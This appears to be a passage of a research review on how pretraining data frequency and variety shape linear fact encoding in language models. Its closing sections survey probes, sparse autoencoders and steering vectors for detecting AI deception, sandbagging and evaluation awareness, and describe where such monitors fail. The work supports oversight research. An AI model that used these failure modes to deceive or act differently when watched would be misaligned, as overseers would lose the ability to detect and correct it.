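Causal inference offers a cheaper approach, which uses the differences that already exist in the data. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, drew a diagram of how they believed facts, wordings, counts and predictions affect one another. They then used it to decide which variables to hold constant, applying the standard formula

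P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) · P(z)

Here do(X) means setting X by intervention, and z stands for the confounders, which affect both X and Y. In this study, X could be whether an object is the one that appears most often with a given subject, and Y could be whether the model predicts that object.

An invented example has equal numbers of top objects (those that appear most often with their subject) and other objects. Half of the top objects have high co-occurrence counts, but only 10% of the others do. The table shows how often the model predicts each kind.

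| Co-occurrence count | Top object | Other object |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 40% |
| Low | 10% | 5% |

The model predicts top objects 35% of the time and others 8.5% of the time, a difference of 26.5 points. Most of this difference arises because a larger share of the top objects have high counts. Overall, 30% of objects have high counts, so the adjusted effect is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5 points.

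Elazar and colleagues applied the method to 32 models from the BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa families. The table shows the estimated effects, in percentage points, of three patterns in the data.

| Model | Exact sentence appears in training | Object is the most common one with the wording | Object is the most common one with the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
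| RoBERTa base (retrained) | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

The effect of the subject's most common object reached 58 points for the capital-to-country relation and was close to zero for people's occupations. Models with random weights showed effects near zero for this pattern, as expected.

The tests included prompts with a different relation, such as "was sold to" in place of "is a product of", to check whether a model ignores the relation. A model that gives the subject's most common partner for both is relying on co-occurrence instead of the stated relation. High accuracy on a frequent relation could therefore come partly from this shortcut.

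These estimates are weaker evidence than retraining because they are valid only if the diagram includes every confounder, which no one can check from the data. The adjustment for counts also puts all counts above 1,000 in one group, so it treats "Paris" with "France" (31,535 shared sentences) as comparable to "Paris" with "Germany" (3,042). Differences within this group could explain some of the remaining effect.

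### Changing how much text covers a topic

AI developers have practical reasons to change how often whole topics appear in pretraining data. Anyone can continue training an open-weights model, so an outsider may be able to undo training that taught it to refuse dangerous requests. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filtered hazardous knowledge out of the pretraining data and reports that this safeguard resists such tampering.

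In 2026, Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues varied how much of the pretraining text discussed AI systems behaving well or badly. More text about misbehaving AI made the models more likely to misbehave in tests, and more text about well-behaved AI made them less likely to.

Changes of this size show that pretraining data affects behaviour, but they don't show that word frequency is the cause. Filtering out a topic removes its terms, their co-occurrences, related words and explanations together. Adding text about AI misbehaviour changes what the corpus claims about AI as well as how often it mentions the subject.

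### Testing linear encoding before and after

Most of these experiments measure accuracy, probabilities or behaviour, so they show that changing the data changes what a model can answer, but not that it changes whether the model represents a relation linearly. Wei and colleagues come closest, because they probed the models' vectors after changing the data. But their probes were small neural networks, which can succeed even if the vectors don't encode number linearly.

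Nadkarni and colleagues' method could directly test whether linearity depends on co-occurrences and not only on the number of related words, because it produces matched checkpoints with and without edits to the training data. Researchers could remove the documents that mention any country together with its capital, retrain, and fit an LRE for capitals to both versions. A clearly lower causality score for the LRE in the edited version would suggest that linearity does depend on these co-occurrences. The edit would have to cover far more than 150 or 500 training steps, since earlier batches could otherwise preserve the linear structure.

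## Experiments that train small models on controlled data

Nadkarni and colleagues could edit only a few hundred steps of a large model's training, so earlier batches still contained the facts they wanted to remove. Researchers can avoid this by training a small model from scratch on text they wrote themselves. They can then set how often each fact appears, how many ways it is worded, and which other facts appear beside it, and change one of these while holding the rest constant.

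These experiments are limited in scale and realism. Most of their models have between 11 million and 700 million parameters, compared with seven billion for OLMo-7B, and their text is much more regular than web pages. The invented facts are also usually independent of one another. An invented person's birthplace does not help the model predict their employer, whereas a real country's capital is tied to its language, currency and government. The word-vector theories attribute linear directions to such networks of related words, so a corpus without them may leave out part of the cause.

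### Repetition or varied wording

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether repeating a text is enough for a model to learn the facts in it:

1. Write biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each has six sentences, which give the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city.
2. Train a model from scratch on the biographies alone.
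3. Fine-tune it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"
4. Ask it the same kinds of questions about the other half.

When each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the model reproduced the facts in the text with over 99% accuracy but correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half. It did best on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name. A model with 682 million parameters also failed, even after training on every biography 1,350 times.

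Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear classifiers on the model's last layer at several points in each biography to find out when the model had a fact available. The table shows how often a classifier identified the first token of the employer's name before the text stated any fact about the person. Always guessing the most common token would be right 1.5% of the time.

| Biographies of each person | Employer identified | Questions answered |
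|---|---|---|
| One | about 2% | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 5.5% | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 97.0% | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 96.6% |

With a fixed order, the model can predict the employer from the birth date and university before it, without connecting the employer to the name. If the order varies, the employer sometimes comes first, and the model can predict it only from the name. Using the person's full name in every sentence instead of a pronoun had a similar effect. With five wordings in a fixed order, this change raised the classifier's accuracy from 5.5% to 98.1%.

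Allen-Zhu and Li also gave the model only a person's name and trained a classifier to predict that person's attributes from the model's internal representation. The classifier's accuracy closely tracked the share of questions the model could answer. Fine-tuning could make a fact usable if the classifier could predict it from the name.

This experiment is the most direct evidence that variety, not only count, produces linear encoding. Each biography names both the person and the employer, so the number of documents containing both would be the same in all four conditions if the model trained on the same number of biographies in each. Allen-Zhu and Li kept the training settings constant, which suggests that it did. The experiment gives a reason to doubt Merullo and colleagues' speculation that the way a text presents a fact has little effect on whether an LRE forms. It doesn't contradict their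 correlation, because a fact that appears thousands of times on the web usually appears in many wordings and orders.

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment is a limited test of linearity. They call their probes "nearly linear" because they also trained a small change to the model's input embeddings. They did not fit LREs, so they did not test whether one affine map could give every person's employer. Five versions of a biography were enough, but each version appeared many times, so the result does not show that a model can learn a fact from five mentions.

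Variety matters for general statements too, though the evidence is weaker. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) added text about two invented categories, "valins", who are poor, and "pezzdens", which are fast, to TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories. They trained models with 68 million parameters on different kinds of text about these categories, then tested whether context changed the models' predictions sensibly. For example, a strong engine should make "fast" more likely for an airplane, a broken engine should make it less likely, and a red body should make no difference.

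| Training text about the categories | Irrelevant details do not raise the probability | Helpful contexts raise it | All comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, repeated | 90% | 3% | 47% |
| Contexts that strengthen or weaken the link | 35% | 62% | 49% |
| All types, introduced from easy to hard | 46% | 51% | 49% |

Models trained on a randomly shuffled mixture of all types did best overall, passing 51% of the comparisons, but guessing would pass half of them. The averages combine comparisons that models nearly always passed with others they nearly always failed. Mun and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data matters more than raw exposure, but they inserted text at the same rate in every condition. Their experiment shows that composition matters at a fixed count, but it cannot show whether composition matters more than exposure.

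### Help from well-covered facts

A fact's encoding can also depend on text about other facts. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 invented people, called celebrities, with five varied and shuffled biographies each. They fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on the original people, who had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own text had not changed. Probes showed that the model had also connected the original people's attributes more directly to their names. Adding general text from WikiBook instead did not have this effect.

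The model seems to have learned from the celebrities' biographies how to store a person's attributes, and then stored everyone's attributes that way. This supports the idea that a relation becomes linear as a whole, with common examples helping rare ones. It could explain why the average count over a relation's pairs predicts linearity even when most pairs appear far less often than that. However, half of the people in this experiment were celebrities, and their biographies had the same format as everyone else's. In a real corpus, text about famous people may differ a great deal from text about obscure ones.

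### Linear structure among equally common facts

Models can also develop linear structure when no fact is more common than another. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* studied an artificial world in which each relation pairs every subject with a different, randomly chosen answer. It proved that a one-layer transformer can store all the facts using vectors whose dimension grows in proportion to R · log N, for N subjects and R relations. Doubling the number of subjects therefore adds only a fixed number of dimensions per relation.

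In the proof, each subject's vector contains a code for its answer to every relation, and a small network picks out the code for the relation in the question. Models trained by gradient descent learned a similar solution, in which each subject vector was approximately a sum of one vector per answer. When the small network was frozen and the subject vectors were replaced with ones suited to an entirely new set of random facts, the network gave the right answers without retraining. The facts were therefore in the subject vectors, and the network had learned only how to select among them.

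Random pairings have no related words to support them, so linear encoding requires neither differences in frequency nor a network of associations. Frequency can still matter in real models, because the artificial corpus contains only these facts and repeats them until the model learns them, whereas a model trained on web text has to use the same limited capacity for rare facts and everything else.

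The direction that separates true statements from false ones may come from a different statistic. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that it forms because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. In a set of news articles with labelled events, 2.1% were certainly false. If falsehoods were spread at random, two events from the same article would both be false about 0.04% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%.

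They tested the idea on small transformers, using sequences of two facts, each with a subject and an attribute. In most sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A model that can tell whether the first fact is true can therefore predict the second one better. If a share ρ of the sequences is true and there are many possible attributes, the gain per prediction is

H(ρ) = −ρ · log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) · log₂(1 − ρ)

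This is 1 bit when half of the sequences are true but about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the models first memorised the facts and then, more slowly, developed hidden states from which a linear classifier could tell true sequences from false ones.

Ravfogel and colleagues explain the direction with a simplified model. When the attribute is correct, the terms that the subject and the attribute add to the hidden state partly cancel, so the vector is shorter. Layer normalization then rescales all vectors to the same length, which enlarges the remaining parts of the shorter ones. They prove that without layer normalization, no linear classifier could separate correct from incorrect attributes in their model.

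All subjects are equally common in this design, so word frequency cannot explain the direction. But frequency still determines what counts as true, because the correct attribute is the one that usually follows the subject. If a corpus repeated a popular myth more often than its correction, the same mechanism would lead a model to represent the myth as true.

### Uneven distributions

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, adapted Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies to test how the uneven frequencies found in real corpora affect learning. For each person, they tested their main model, which had 44 million parameters, on sentence templates not used for that person in training.

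The model learned in three phases. It first learned which attributes are common overall, such as popular universities. Its performance then stayed flat, at the level of a model that knows nothing about individuals, before it began to learn who attended which university. The flat phase grew almost in proportion to the number of people, which fits a count-based explanation, since each person appears less often in a larger population. But the flat phase also depended on the network's attention, and it disappeared when Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with the attention patterns of a model that had already passed it.

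Each biography is about person i with probability proportional to 1/i^α. When α = 0, everyone is equally common, and when α = 1, the distribution follows Zipf's law. For example, in 100,000 biographies of 1,000 people, each person has 100 on average if α = 0. If α = 0.7, the most common person has about 4,200 and the rarest about 34.

The flat phase was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8. Repeating data about a small group of people seems to help the model learn how to connect names to facts, and it can then use the same method for everyone. After that, uneven data slow learning because rare people take longest to learn. Training first on a small group and then on everyone equally gave better results than keeping either distribution throughout.

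Uneven distributions also give models a misleading shortcut. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" Brazil is about 15 times as large, but OLMo 2's training data mention France about three times as often.

Researchers trained models with 163 million parameters on natural text from OLMo 2's corpus, mixed with artificial sentences that compare countries. At each checkpoint, they fitted a regression to predict the model's choices from how often each country had appeared in the training data so far, the order of the countries in the question, and the countries' true sizes. They measured the importance of each factor by how much the regression's accuracy fell without it.

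| Share of comparison sentences in the data | What the model's choices depended on, in order |
|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | Frequency, then position in the question |
| 0.1% | Frequency, then position, then the correct answer from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Frequency, then the correct answer within 1,000 steps |

Choosing the more frequently mentioned country is a reasonable first guess, because larger countries tend to appear more often in text (r = 0.62 between the logarithms of area and mentions). When Chan and colleagues trained models on natural text selected to mention all countries about equally often, the frequency phase, in which models make this guess, became much weaker. It nearly disappeared when the comparison sentences were balanced too, and those models learned the correct answers soonest. An earlier abstract of *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*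 states that the phase disappears, but the full paper says only that it weakens.

Chan and colleagues found the same order in the OLMo 2 models, which train only on natural text. At the first checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency was the most important factor in 15 of 18 versions of the test, including 8 of the 9 that asked for the smaller value. The more common name is usually wrong in those 9 versions, so the frequency effect was not just early knowledge of the answers. The models with one and seven billion parameters never got past choosing by position. The 13-billion-parameter model learned the correct comparison after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion.

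The evidence that frequency causes the first phase comes only from the small models. Balancing the mentions meant leaving out many passages about the United States and adding passages about rarely mentioned places, which also changed the topics of the text. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for this.

Their paper describes Zucchet and colleagues as finding that balanced data shorten the flat phase, but Zucchet and colleagues found the opposite. The studies' results are still compatible. Repeating a few entities can help a model learn how to retrieve facts, but when a model must compare two entities, an uneven distribution gives it a shortcut that it has to unlearn. In both studies, rare entities benefit from more even exposure later in training. Neither study tested whether the distribution changes how linearly models encode facts.

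### Patterns that replace each other

A model can also lose a rule while the evidence for it remains in the training data. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained models with 11.5 million parameters and tested them on phrases such as "Sue cried because", where the next pronoun should be "she". One model trained on web text chose the right pronoun 94% of the time by step 925 and almost never by step 3,500, though it still chose "he" correctly for boys' names. It had come to follow the general preference for "he" in the web text instead of the rule.

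On TinyStories, where "she" follows a girl's name far more often, the rule survived in all nine runs. Li and Sreedhar conclude that the frequency of a rule's examples in the data determines whether the rule survives. Because the two corpora differ in many other ways, Li and Sreedhar also edited TinyStories. For the rule that "an" comes before a vowel sound, they changed some correct uses of "an" to "a" and left the rest of the text unchanged.

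| Share of "an" changed to "a" | Correct examples per incorrect one | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.4 | 96% |
| 50% | 0.92 | 67% |
| 67% | 0.47 | 49% |
| 75% | 0.32 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 13% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

Changing half of the cases lowered accuracy by 29 points, even though the corpus still contained the other half of the original examples of the rule. This suggests that competition from incorrect examples did more damage than having fewer correct ones, which agrees with Wei and colleagues' finding that competing verb forms caused errors in BERT.

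Li and Sreedhar also inserted examples of the pronoun rule into the web text, at up to three times their density in TinyStories, but the rule did not reliably survive in any run. Frequency therefore cannot be the only factor in whether a rule survives, and their "support-frequency law" describes how rules are lost better than how they are created.

The loss also affected the models' representations. As the rule failed on web text, accuracy in decoding the name's gender from the hidden state where the model predicts the pronoun fell towards chance. In the TinyStories runs, the gender stayed easy to decode. Li and Sreedhar ran this analysis after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned tests. In the BERT experiments, competition changed the answers but left the information in the vectors intact. Competition may thus affect the representations or only the answers,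 depending on the model and the task.

The effect may be weaker in larger models. Among the public Pythia models, the smallest lost the pronoun rule most completely, and models with 410 million parameters or more kept it.

New facts can displace old ones in a similar way. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training their model on new people, its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. They attribute the loss to new facts overwriting old ones in the feed-forward layers, because the model's attention patterns hardly changed and a much simpler network without attention behaved the same way. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the forgetting but did not prevent the initial drop.

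### How long co-occurrence matters

The influence of co-occurrence may also fade during training. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how models connect words to the things they describe. They used transcripts of adults talking with children, which include notes about the scene. They gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so a model has to learn from the data that "book" in the notes and "book" in speech are connected.

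For 100 common nouns, the experiments measured how much more predictable the spoken word became when the matching scene word was present instead of a different one. They also counted how often each noun's scene and spoken tokens appeared in the same 512-token chunk of training text. Early in training, the logarithm of this count explained an increasing share of the differences between words, but that share later fell while the models continued to improve. This happened in transformers and in Mamba-2, a newer design without attention. In LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, co-occurrence explained more and more of the differences, but the models learned little of the connection between scene and spoken words.

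Wu and colleagues conclude that transformers begin with co-occurrence and later rely on richer features. They found attention heads that carry information from the scene word to the point where the model predicts the spoken word, and switching these heads off made that word harder for the model to predict. The falling share could also have a simpler explanation. All the test words were common, so once each had appeared often enough, further differences in count may have stopped mattering. Merullo and colleagues' results suggest a similar threshold for relations, which are consistently linear above a certain count.

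Raw count therefore remains a plausible cause for rare items and early in training, but it is not sufficient. Allen-Zhu and Li's model trained on the same biographies hundreds of times, yet most facts were not readable from people's names. Their results suggest that 2,000 copies of one page about a star would do much less to make its constellation linearly readable than 2,000 different pages would, even though both would reach OLMo-7B's threshold by raw count. The difference could matter in real corpora such as the Pile, where most documents are duplicates.

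## Probes and steering vectors for rarely discussed safety concepts

Safety researchers want to detect some concepts in a model's activations because its answers may not reveal them. One is evaluation awareness, in which a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use and may behave differently during tests. Another is strategic deception, in which a model misleads people to reach a goal. A linear probe could alert overseers to either one, and a steering vector could weaken it.

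Merullo and colleagues found that factual relations are consistently linear only when their subject-object pairs co-occur in pretraining data more than about 1,100 to 4,400 times on average, depending on the model. Web text contains a great deal about cities and about whether people liked a film, but probably much less about language models that suspect they are being tested. If frequency shapes directions for behaviours as it seems to shape factual relations, the directions that probes and steering vectors use for rarely discussed safety concepts may be weak or absent.

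The threshold may not carry over to safety concepts, because it applies to pairs of names. In the word-vector theories, a direction also depends on how many related words vary with the same attribute. Fiction, news and court reports contain plenty about lying, exams and inspections, so a model might have a strong direction for deception in general but a weak one for deception by an AI system.

Rarity can cause three problems. If a concept is rare in the pretraining data, the model may not learn a clear direction for it. If researchers have few labelled examples, they may estimate the direction badly even when the model has learned a clear one. If the behaviour is rare in use, most of a probe's alarms may be false even when the probe is accurate.

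### Corpus frequency and concept quality

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested whether concepts with rarer words are easier to steer, the opposite of the concern above. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains 128 small networks called experts, and a router picks eight for each token. For each of nine concepts, they found the experts that the concept's words used most often. They then pushed the router towards those experts while the model continued 60 neutral prompts, such as "Let me tell you about", and compared the results with those from pushing it towards random experts.

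Religion and money steered strongly, law steered weakly, and medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time did not steer reliably. The correlation between word frequency and steerability was only 0.11, but with nine concepts the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.60 to 0.72, so the result is compatible with a strong effect in either direction. All nine concepts are also common topics. The method changes which experts run instead of adding a steering vector, and when steering concepts, it changed the next-word probabilities much more than the text the model wrote.

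*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of when models acquire a concept. One model labelled examples of text by a given criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model saw only the labelled examples and tried to write the criterion. The researchers estimated how capable models must be for the second model to recover each criterion.

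They counted how often the words in each criterion's name, and adjacent pairs of those words, appear in Dolma. If models acquire frequent concepts earlier, the correlation between frequency and the required capability should be negative. Across 1,270 criteria in eight domains, the correlation was 0.033 (confidence interval −0.022 to 0.088). A separate test on 37 criteria did not support the frequency explanation either.

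The narrow interval makes this stronger evidence than the nine-concept test, but the counts are crude. "Active voice" consists of common words, yet models acquired it late, and counts of its words are a poor measure of how often text discusses the grammatical idea. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which would also affect safety concepts, since "test" and "aware" are common words even if discussions of evaluation awareness are rare. The experiment also measured whether models can pass on a concept in writing, not whether they represent it linearly.

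*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) similarly tested, on 11 tasks, whether models can state more of the reasons behind a preference in fields that Dolma covers more densely. It found no such pattern, with a correlation of 0.12 (p = 0.73) between coverage and the share of reasons left unstated, though one generic phrase dominated the count for each field.

### Sparse autoencoders and rare concepts

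A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without labelled examples. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given token. If x is the activation, the SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction for feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty that keeps the number of active features small.

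In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Some of the features they found relate to lying, deception and power-seeking. They warn against reading too much into the presence of these features, because a model can represent the concept of lying without telling lies.

They also tested which concepts get their own feature, using 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had one, while rarely mentioned elements did not. In each SAE, a concept had an even chance of getting a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features (those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens). The last column of the table gives the approximate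 value of this frequency.

| Features in the SAE | Dead features | Live features | Even chance of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | One mention per 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | One mention per 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | One mention per 12 million tokens |

The largest SAE had 32 times as many features as the smallest but reached concepts only about 11 times as rare, because most of its features were dead. If the rarity of the concepts an SAE can reach scales with its number of live features, a concept mentioned once per billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live features.

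The training objective helps explain this pattern, because giving a concept its own feature reduces the error only on tokens where the concept occurs. If features for two concepts would reduce the error equally per occurrence, but one concept occurs 1,000 times as often, the feature for the common concept reduces the total loss 1,000 times as much. An SAE with a limited number of features therefore minimizes its loss by prioritizing common concepts.

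A missing SAE feature does not show that the model lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. An SAE can also describe a concept by combining features, such as one for large cities that are not capitals and one for places in New York State.

It is also unclear whether a concept's frequency in the model's pretraining data or in the SAE's training data matters. The SAEs were trained on a mixture of text very similar to the model's pretraining data, so the comparison cannot separate what the model learned from what the SAE learned. If the SAE's data is the limit, researchers could train it on more text about deception without retraining the model. Templeton and colleagues counted concepts by searching for single words, which would not work well for evaluation awareness.

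Rarity can also make features less dependable. *Position* (2025), which argues that SAEs should find the same features in every training run, reports that this consistency depends on feature frequency. In image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a failed match for a rare bird attribute, purple underparts. None of the four images retrieved for the feature showed a bird with purple underparts.

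### What predicts whether steering works

Researchers usually build a steering vector by averaging the differences in activations between paired examples that do and do not show a behaviour. Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested this method on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They used 40 sets of questions, most of them multiple-choice questions about a model's personality or potentially dangerous behaviours.

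They added the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how much the model favoured the answer that shows the behaviour. Steerability is the slope of the line through these results. In several sets, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. Part of the variation came from the format, as some vectors worked better when the intended answer was A than when it was B, although the researchers had balanced the positions in the training examples. This happened even for a set of questions about whether the model is aware that it is a language model.

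The same behaviours tended to be steerable in both models, so steerability seems to depend more on the dataset than on the model. This could be because developers pretrain on similar web text, or because the questions are flawed.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined 36 such datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat. The vectors moved about a third of all test questions the wrong way, with a range of 3% to 50% between datasets. Two properties of the activations predicted which behaviours steer well:

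- Agreement between the differences for individual pairs. Suppose two pairs have the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). Their average is (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.98 with it. If the differences are instead (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1), the average is (0.2, 0), and the cosine falls to 0.20. The second average describes neither pair well.
- Separation along the steering vector. In the most steerable datasets, the examples that show the behaviour form a tight cluster well away from the others. In the least steerable ones, the two groups overlap.

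In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) attributes the failures to the method itself, concluding that adding one fixed vector is too simple when the model represents a behaviour non-linearly. Low agreement could be a sign of non-linear representation and might be more common for rare concepts, but he did not compare agreement with word counts.

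Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that researchers often blame the concept for failed steering when they only chose the wrong layer or strength. They searched for the best layer and strength for each concept with a budget of 50 trials. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest agreement between differences reduced the trials needed to reach 95% of the best result by 39.8% on average across three model families.

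Some concepts remained hard to steer after the search. Robertson and colleagues measured "granularity", which is high when the direction for a concept changes from one question to another. Granularity correlated at −0.46 with the best result found, accounting for about 21% of the variance. Evaluation awareness might have high granularity if a model recognises a maths exam and a staged emergency from different clues, but nobody seems to have measured this.

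A stronger predictor is how often the correct answer ranks first when the model's output layer is applied to a hidden state. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used this method, called the logit lens, at every layer and recorded the share for each concept at the best layer. Across 24 sets of two-choice questions, this share correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with how far steering could raise the probability of the intended answer. The result held in five models with roughly 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

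Part of the correlation comes from concepts that the lens cannot read and that do not steer. When Billa included only concepts above 10% accuracy, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B, though it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Across five broader tasks with different formats, such as arithmetic and geography, the correlation was only 0.18. A prediction for a new safety concept could therefore depend heavily on how researchers write the questions.

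Billa also found that a trained linear probe classified answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but steering in the early layers had no effect. Steering at a middle layer, the standard choice, did not change the model's answers about London, while steering at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in Paris. A probe that detects deception accurately therefore may not provide a vector that reduces it.

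His method measures whether the next token is correct, but evaluation awareness has no single correct token. He presents a demonstration on refusals as early evidence that the idea extends further. He also cites work by Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues, who found linear directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that affect its behaviour. This result shows that the approach works in a much larger recent model, but people write about emotions constantly, so it is weak evidence about rare concepts.

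None of these predictors uses corpus counts. Frequency could still have an effect through them if more frequent concepts develop more consistent directions that are closer to the model's output. Testing this would require measuring the predictors in a model with open training data, such as OLMo, and counting how often each concept appears in that data.

### When labelled examples are scarce

Researchers can estimate a concept's direction badly even when the concept has a clear one. Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from 5 to 30 randomly chosen examples varied too much for the team to compare different ways of writing the prompts. With 200 to 500 examples, repeated estimates for the same kind of prompt were almost identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99.

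*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that, for a vegan persona, vectors built from few examples worked best at low strengths, while those built from many kept improving as the strength rose. The average difference between the positive and negative examples shrank as the dataset grew, yet steering improved. The paper concludes that measures of separation predict steering poorly, which seems to conflict with Braun and colleagues. The conflict may arise because the two papers measured separation differently. The size of the raw difference depends on chance in small samples, whereas Braun and colleagues measured separation relative to the spread of the examples.

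Collecting more examples helps only if they show the right behaviour. Researchers have few natural cases of strategic deception, so they usually produce examples by instructing a model to lie. This solves the shortage, but the resulting probe or steering vector can represent following instructions to lie instead of strategic deception.

### Probes for deception

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained deception probes on short true and false statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and tested them on ten datasets of longer model responses. It also built 11 more training sets about different kinds of facts to test whether the subject matter changes the probe. It argues that no single probe covers every type of deception and that researchers should match the probe to the type. However, its most favourable comparison reported the best-scoring probe for each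 dataset, and an overseer could not identify that probe without knowing which responses were deceptive.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) shows how much worse probes can perform on new kinds of deception. The researchers trained a probe on role-playing examples in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and insider trading scenarios. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The middle column shows the result after they kept only the principal components that seemed to relate to deception, and the last column shows the result of a greedy search for the best components.

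| Test | Original probe | Selected components | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |
| Insider trading, reporting | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |

The original probe already scored 0.874 on a third test, about confirming insider trading. For at least two of the three tests, then, the activations contained more usable linear information than the original probe captured. A poor score on a new kind of deception does not show that the model lacks a direction for it. The greedy search gives an upper bound, and the experiment covers one model and one layer.

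Probes may also fail because they detect style instead of deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes at four model sizes, including 4 and 27 billion parameters. All three of its main datasets used different system prompts (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) to produce honest and deceptive answers, so a probe could detect the style that each prompt causes. Training on more varied styles helped probes generalise, but the paper could not establish whether they had learned deception or a more robust sign of which prompt the model had received. It also warns that instructed deception may differ from deception that serves a model's own goals.

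*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a stricter test for probes trained on instructed lies, scoring them, without retraining, on three other kinds of lie. The dataset defines a lie by comparing the answer with what the model said in separate, neutral conversations, so nobody can identify the lies from the transcript alone. The paper also compares rescaling the activations with statistics from the probe's training examples, as an auditor would have to, and with statistics from the whole test set, which can hide a shift between the training and test data.

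Earlier probes for true statements failed on negations, so *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks transfer to new data above accuracy on the original data. Some results on recent models are much better than those in the table. For example, von Klinski and colleagues found near-perfect scores for a few probes. So strong probes exist for some forms of deception, and the main doubt is whether they work on forms that researchers have not yet collected examples of.

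### Probes for evaluation awareness

Probes for evaluation awareness have a simpler confound. Researchers often train them to separate benchmark questions from ordinary requests, but benchmarks have a recognisable layout, such as a question followed by lettered options. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) changed the format and type of text while controlling for whether the prompt was a test. Probes that had separated tests from ordinary use no longer generalised, because they had relied heavily on the format. This does not show that the models were unaware of being tested.

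*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested how well ten probes could predict, from a model organism's activations, whether its output would contain a particular marker. A model organism is a model that researchers give a behaviour in order to study it. Prediction was best from activations just before the model began to reason. The best probe there had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks, but on two of them its confidence interval included 0.5, which is chance.

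Four directions, each built by subtracting one group of examples from another, had median scores of 0.45 to 0.56 across four benchmarks, and all four directions scored below chance on one of them, WildChat. One direction scored 0.931 on another benchmark but had a median of 0.485, so testing on that benchmark alone would have made it look excellent.

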